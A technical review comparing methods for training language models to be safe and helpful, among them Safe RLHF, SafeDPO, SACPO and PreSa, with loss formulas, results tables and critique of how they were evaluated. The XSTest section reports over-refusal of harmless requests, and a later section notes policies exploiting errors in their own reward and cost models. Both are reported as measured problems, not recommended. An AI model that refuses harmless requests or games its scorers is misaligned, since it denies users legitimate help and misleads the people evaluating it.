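The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together train the cost model, C. Let y_a be the more harmful response of a pair and y_b the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The loss is

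$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_a)-C(x,y_b)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_a\,C(x,y_a)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_b\,C(x,y_b)\big)\Big]$$

The first term gives the more harmful response the higher cost. The other two set the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero by pushing the costs of unsafe responses above it and those of safe responses below it. Two unsafe responses might end up with costs of 1 and 4, for example. Their safety labels are identical, so the cost model can only learn from the rankings that one is much worse.

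Training must keep the average cost plus a constant d at or below zero, so a larger d is stricter. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the same constraint as an average cost of at most d, which makes a larger d looser. Copying a value of d therefore requires knowing which convention the code uses.

Each training step has four parts:

1. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model and the cost model score them.
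3. PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, makes responses with high reward and low cost more likely. A multiplier λ sets how much cost counts against reward.
4. λ rises if the average cost is over the limit and falls if it is under.

Ji and colleagues divide the combined loss by 1 + λ, so that a large λ shifts weight towards safety without making the updates bigger. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also take images, spells out the last step:

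$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

J_C is a moving average of the cost relative to the limit, and α is a learning rate. With α = 0.1 and λ = 1, an average cost 2 above the limit raises λ to 1.22, and an average 2 below the limit lowers λ to 0.82.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. High weights favored safety at the expense of helpfulness, and low weights did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the adjustable multiplier did.

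Safe RLHF ran the whole procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B. Each round used newly annotated responses and new reward and cost models, and from the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still drew harmful responses. The share of responses that annotators marked harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters also found the final model more helpful than the original, by a margin equivalent to winning about 89% of comparisons.

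### Simpler methods that keep a multiplier

SACPO, from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), needs two offline training stages, one on helpfulness data and one on safety data, and a value of λ chosen in advance. The helpfulness-trained model becomes the reference model for the safety stage, which uses β/λ in place of β. This works because DPO's exact solution splits into two factors. If g is a safety score,

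$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r+\lambda g}{\beta}\right) = \Big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right)\Big]\exp\!\left(\frac{g}{\beta/\lambda}\right)$$

The part in square brackets is the model from the helpfulness stage, apart from a constant. The order of the stages makes no difference in theory.

Huang and colleagues propose two methods, MoCAN and PeCAN, that find the best multiplier before training. MoCAN needs a reward model and a cost model. PeCAN replaces each of these with an extra language model.

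### What each route costs

Kim and colleagues timed SafeDPO and Safe RLHF on the same 7-billion-parameter model, using a machine with 16 A100 GPUs.

| | SafeDPO | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Helpfulness rankings, safety labels | The same, plus harmlessness rankings |
| Networks in use during training | 2 | 6 |
| New responses during training | None | At every step |
| Training the reward and cost models | – | 37 minutes |
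| Training the language model | 23 minutes | 9 hours 9 minutes |
| Settings to tune beyond DPO's | 1 | At least 8 |

Reinforcement learning takes 94% of Safe RLHF's time, so downloading ready-made reward and cost models would save little time. The four extra networks are the reward model, the cost model and, for each of these, a second network that estimates the final score before the response is complete. Needing fewer labels helps only teams that annotate their own data, because the PKU-SafeRLHF files already include harmlessness rankings.

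### SafeDPO against Safe RLHF and SACPO

Kim and colleagues trained Safe RLHF for one round with its official code, starting from the same reference model as SafeDPO. They downloaded the released models for SACPO and its variant P-SACPO. Each model generated one answer to each test prompt. They scored the answers with the "unified" reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues built from all three rounds of their data, and separately with GPT-4.

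| Method | Helpfulness, reward model | Harmless ratio, cost model | Helpfulness, GPT-4 | Harmless ratio, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 4.23 | 88.97% | 7.68 | 96.62% |
| SACPO | 2.80 | 89.60% | 7.59 | 96.12% |
| P-SACPO | 3.88 | 85.46% | 7.69 | 94.11% |
| SafeDPO | 4.61 | 96.87% | 8.14 | 100% |

SafeDPO ranks first in every column. On 798 prompts, the cost model classified 25 of SafeDPO's responses as unsafe, compared with 88 of Safe RLHF's. Only Safe RLHF gave an unsafe response on 72 of the prompts, and only SafeDPO did on nine.

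Repeat runs with three random seeds support the result. Helpfulness averaged 4.38 for SafeDPO and 3.25 for Safe RLHF, with a standard error of 0.54 for Safe RLHF. Average cost differed more clearly, at −6.23 for SafeDPO and −2.66 for Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF also varied about five times as much from run to run, so a team using it should plan for several runs of nearly ten hours each.

Human raters saw almost no difference. Five of them labeled two responses from each model to 100 of the test questions.

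| Method | Safe | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.430 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

A gap of 0.011 over 200 responses is about two responses. The raters' literal definition of helpfulness explains the reference model's high score, but not why the safety gap shrank from eight points to one. The human raters also judged about 6% of SafeDPO's responses unsafe, whereas GPT-4 judged none unsafe on the full test set, so the 100% in the table is partly due to GPT-4's leniency.

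SafeDPO appears to perform about as well as one round of Safe RLHF on this dataset, with a small fraction of the computing time.

### Refusals on XSTest

Kim and colleagues also tested the models on XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts and its 250 harmless ones, which include a question about killing someone in a video game. They counted partial refusals as refusals.

| Method | Harmless ratio, unsafe prompts | Over-refusal, harmless prompts |
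|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |
| SACPO | 86% | 2.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| P-SACPO | 84.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO, less harmful response wins | 81.5% | 4% |
| DPO, minus pairs with an unsafe winner | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO, more helpful response wins | 14.5% | 0% |

SafeDPO gave 31 fewer harmful answers than Safe RLHF and refused 23 more harmless requests. Which model is better depends on what users ask. At these rates, if a service received 100 harmless but alarming requests for every dangerous one, switching from Safe RLHF to SafeDPO would cause about 59 extra refusals for each harmful answer it prevented. The tradeoff would be much better for a service that received a far larger share of dangerous requests.

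Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to SafeDPO's hard constraint, although the constraint doesn't require refusing harmless requests. The table also has only one setting of each method. Safe RLHF with a larger d might also approach 100% and refuse more, and SafeDPO with a smaller margin might refuse less. Comparing the methods properly would mean varying these settings and checking which refuses less at the same level of safety.

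### MoCAN and PeCAN

Kim and colleagues tried several settings for these two methods. They ran the official code and used the unified reward and cost models as judges.

| Method | λ | Helpfulness | Harmless ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeCAN | 3.2 | 0.61 | 90.63% |
| PeCAN | 1.0 | 0.85 | 87.88% |
| PeCAN | 0.15 | 5.35 | 48.38% |
| MoCAN | 2.0 | 5.97 | 49.75% |
| MoCAN | 0.9 | 6.02 | 45.13% |
| MoCAN | 0.5 | 6.51 | 40.13% |
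| MoCAN | 0.1 | 5.97 | 40.50% |

None of the seven models is both safe and helpful. PeCAN becomes safe only by giving up nearly all its gain in helpfulness, and MoCAN barely becomes safer. However, the tested values of λ may not show either method at its best. PeCAN's harmless ratio jumps by 40 points between λ = 0.15 and λ = 1.0, and any good compromise would lie between those values, where nothing was tested. MoCAN's harmless ratio was still rising at the largest λ tested. The values follow an experiment in the original paper, so they weren't chosen to make the methods look bad.

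### When the judge resembles the training signal

Safe RLHF looks far better when it is evaluated with models similar to those used to train it. Kim and colleagues scored the same methods with the reward and cost models released from the first round of Safe RLHF. These closely resemble the models used in their own Safe RLHF run, and the two reward models have nearly identical training data, architecture and settings.

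| Judge | Method | Helpfulness | Average harmlessness | Harmless ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-round models | Safe RLHF | 10 | 11.82 | 91.25% |
| First-round models | SafeDPO | 1.35 | 7.65 | 96% |
| Unified models | Safe RLHF | 4.23 | 3.63 | 88.97% |
| Unified models | SafeDPO | 4.61 | 5.97 | 96.87% |

The two judges score helpfulness on different scales, so scores can only be compared within a judge. Safe RLHF scores much higher on helpfulness and average harmlessness when judged by the first-round models, but lower on both when judged by the unified models. This is probably because reinforcement learning found responses that its own reward and cost models overrate, which is a known risk of optimizing against a learned score.

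SafeDPO has the higher harmless ratio under both judges, though. Even in the evaluation that favors it, Safe RLHF has more unsafe responses despite its better average, as one would expect from a method that limits only the average.

The unified models aren't neutral either. They come from the same Peking University annotation project as the labels used to train SafeDPO, so they may reflect the same standard of safety. They also make mistakes. Dai and colleagues found that the unified cost model correctly classified 85.83% of responses and correctly ranked 70.44% of pairs in held-out data.

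GPT-4's scores have a different bias, because they count safety as part of helpfulness. One test prompt was a request for the best scams to take people's money. The model trained with DPO on helpfulness listed eight, with explanations, and GPT-4 gave it 1 or 2 out of 10 for helpfulness. SafeDPO suggested investing or taking a side job and scored between 8 and 10. SafeDPO's high helpfulness score from GPT-4 therefore partly reflects its safety.

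To reduce this effect, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare only pairs in which both responses were safe. GPT-5.1 judged SafeDPO's response more helpful in 59.66% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and 73.90% of those with SACPO. But it also preferred SafeDPO's response in 62.11% of comparisons with the model trained on helpfulness alone, which received by far the highest helpfulness score from the reward model. Either the reward model scores ordinary safe answers very inaccurately, or GPT-5.1 still favors the more cautious of two safe responses.

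The training conditions also favored SafeDPO. Safe RLHF ran with a batch size of 8 to avoid running out of memory, and a smaller batch gives noisier estimates of the average cost. It also had only one round, without the new annotation and attack prompts that Dai and colleagues used to reach 2.45% harmful responses. The released SACPO models used their developers' settings. Every test except XSTest used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, the dataset SafeDPO was trained on.

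Nguyen and colleagues compared their Bregman method with both Safe RLHF and SafeDPO and found that theirs performed best. A comparison by a group with no method of its own to promote would be stronger evidence than another result like this one.

### The bi-factorial model against Beaver and Llama 2

Zhang and colleagues compared their main Mistral-7B model with two existing models trained for safety with reinforcement learning. Beaver is the third-round model from Safe RLHF. Llama 2 is Meta's 7-billion-parameter chat model, which was trained using separate reward models for safety and helpfulness.

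| Model | Training rounds | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Harmless, generated responses | Safety, multiple-choice tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 3 | 1.00 | 91.23% | 52.38% |
| Llama 2 | 6 | 7.60 | 96.21% | 51.38% |
| Bi-factorial | 1 | 13.33 | 95.24% | 59.09% |

The published comparison averages the last two columns, which puts the bi-factorial model first with 77.16%, ahead of Llama 2 with 73.80% and Beaver with 71.80%. Its lead over Llama 2 comes entirely from the multiple-choice tests, which are weak evidence of what a model writes. Llama 2 scores a percentage point higher for safety on generated responses.

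The models also started from different base models, of which Mistral-7B was the newest and strongest. Zephyr, a Mistral-7B model trained only for helpfulness, scores 10.99 on AlpacaEval, well above Beaver and Llama 2. So most of the bi-factorial model's lead in helpfulness probably comes from its base model and its general training data.

Zhang and colleagues say that they reached the same level of safety with less than 10% of the computing and human effort. The figures support that claim about the three finished models, but they can't show that the bi-factorial loss would match Safe RLHF if both started from Mistral-7B.

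### What a cost model adds

A cost model distinguishes degrees of harm. Dai and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing their cost model with a plain safety classifier, which was not trained on which of two unsafe responses is worse. Harmlessness improved much less. So the harmlessness rankings carry useful information, at least for reinforcement learning, which relies on detecting whether a response has become slightly better or worse. But the information is noisy. Their cost models ranked about three-quarters of pairs correctly, and annotators agreed on safety only 66.53% of the time.

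Safe RLHF also lets a developer choose the limit on average cost, and training adjusts the multiplier until the model meets it. SafeDPO's margin affects training but doesn't correspond to any particular amount of harm. Safe RLHF's limit is still on the cost model's scale, so a developer who wants at most one harmful response in a thousand has to find the right value by trial and measurement.

Cost models also allow other kinds of constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one successor to Safe RLHF that replaces the constraint on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the language model frozen and trades off reward against cost during generation. SafeDPO cannot do this because it has no cost score to use after training.

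Perhaps the largest advantage of training against an explicit cost model is feedback on the language model's current responses. If training shifts the language model towards a new kind of harmful answer, Safe RLHF samples that answer and scores it with the cost model. SafeDPO learns from responses that other models wrote before training began, so no pair in its data will penalize the new answer.

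The quality of the feedback depends on the cost model's accuracy in classifying responses, which fell from 95.62% in the first round to around 85% in the next two, perhaps because the attack prompts were harder to judge. A model can also learn to exploit its scorers' mistakes, as the reversal between judges suggests. Dai and colleagues dealt with this by collecting new human labels every round, which is expensive.

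### Safety labels in control tasks

Researchers in robotics have also tried to do without a cost model. In control tasks, a policy chooses one action after another, such as how hard to steer, and small errors in a learned reward or cost can build up over hundreds of steps. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025; presented at AAMAS 2026) proposes PreSa, a method that learns from pairs of short recorded segments of behavior. Each pair has a label for which segment did the task better, and each segment has a label for whether it was safe.

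The preference part is close to DPO, with log-ratios added up over the actions in a segment. Safety enters as a constraint. Let ψ be β times the log-ratio of a whole segment, with later steps possibly discounted, and let z be the average of ψ over the data. PreSa treats the policy as a classifier that considers a segment safe if ψ is above average. The probability it gives to the correct label is

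$$p = \sigma\big((1-2h)(\psi - z)\big)$$

and the average of p over the dataset must be at least δ. Before training, ψ is zero for every segment, so p is 0.5. To reach δ = 0.95, the policy has to move safe segments about 2.9 above the average and unsafe ones about 2.9 below it. A multiplier enforces the constraint as in Safe RLHF, but training checks it on the recorded data, without generating any new behavior.

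PreSa therefore has a stopping point that SafeDPO lacks, since the safety pressure fades once the average p reaches δ. However, individual segments can still fall below δ when the average meets it. The derivation first requires p ≥ δ for every segment and then relaxes this to the mean, much as Safe RLHF relaxes the hard constraint.

Gong and colleagues prove that the average on a large dataset will be close to the average on new segments from the same source. They conclude that a policy that passes the safety check on the data will stay safe in use. The proof doesn't support this conclusion, because a trained policy reaches situations that the recorded behavior didn't, and because p measures how well the policy sorts recorded segments, not how much harm its own actions do.

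The main tests used simulated robots, drones and cars, with 10,000 pairs labeled automatically from the true rewards and costs. A cost below 1 counts as safe. The table averages the paper's results for 17 tasks in three simulators. "Adapted Safe RLHF" learns reward and cost models, then trains offline against them.

| Simulator | PreSa, reward | PreSa, cost | Adapted Safe RLHF, reward | Adapted Safe RLHF, cost |
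|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym (10 tasks) | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 1.50 |
| BulletGym (4 tasks) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.71 |
| MetaDrive (3 tasks) | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.28 |

PreSa stayed within the cost limit on 14 of the 17 tasks, while the adapted Safe RLHF did so on at most five. The tradeoff was lower rewards, especially in BulletGym. The paper reports PreSa's average cost in SafetyGym as 0.78, but the paper's figures for the ten SafetyGym tasks average 0.89.

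A much simpler method did nearly as well as PreSa. It imitates only the complete recordings that met the cost limit, and it was safe on 13 of the 17 tasks, with higher average rewards than PreSa in two of the three simulators. But it needs a correct label for each whole recording. When it had only labeled segments to imitate, its costs in SafetyGym and BulletGym rose well above the limit.

Adjusting the threshold δ changes the cost predictably. On a task in which a drone flies in a circle, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the cost from 2.21 to 0.72 and lowered the reward only from 0.60 to 0.54. Other settings have less predictable effects. Gong and colleagues call the method robust to its two regularization strengths, but on a task with a rolling ball, one intermediate value raised the cost from about 0.1 to 2.8, while the cost stayed low at values on either side.

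In a smaller test with real human feedback on two driving tasks, people judged 85% of PreSa's runs safe, compared with 63% for the adapted Safe RLHF and 77% for a policy trained on one overall preference. With ten runs per seed and three seeds for each task, only the gap between PreSa and Safe RLHF is large enough to be good evidence of a difference.

These results are limited evidence about language models, despite the shared labels. Gong and colleagues accept that learning reward and cost models works for language models, where each prompt gets one response and errors don't build up in the same way. Their version of Safe RLHF also trains entirely offline, so it lacks the original's main advantage. But PreSa does show that an adjustable safety constraint doesn't require a cost model, and the same constraint could be added to a language-model loss.

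### Choosing a route

A team that has helpfulness rankings and safety labels for the same pairs should usually start with SafeDPO. A run at the scale of these experiments takes less than half an hour on a large machine, and even if the result isn't good enough, it provides a baseline for judging methods that need more compute. The main thing to check is over-refusal, particularly for a general assistant that gets many harmless questions about alarming subjects.

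Bi-factorial preference optimization is a reasonable choice when safety pairs make up only part of a larger helpfulness dataset, as in the Mistral experiment. The team would also have to measure its over-refusal, which is unknown. SACPO is suited to helpfulness and safety data that come from separate sources and share no prompts.

If the trained model fails in ways that the data don't cover, a different offline loss is unlikely to help. The cheaper remedy is to have the model answer new prompts, label the answers with a classifier or with people, and train again, as Zhang and colleagues did once with Zephyr. This provides some of the feedback that Safe RLHF gets from sampling, with a much simpler setup. Full Safe RLHF makes more sense for a team that can pay for new annotation in every round and expects attackers to keep adapting.

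A cost model is also worth building when some harms are much worse than others. A medical assistant might be allowed to make an occasional careless remark about diet but never to recommend a dangerous dose, and a yes/no label would mark both simply as unsafe. Even with a cost model, a limit on average cost could let many mild answers offset one dangerous dose, so the team should set a separate limit for severe harm or block those responses outright.
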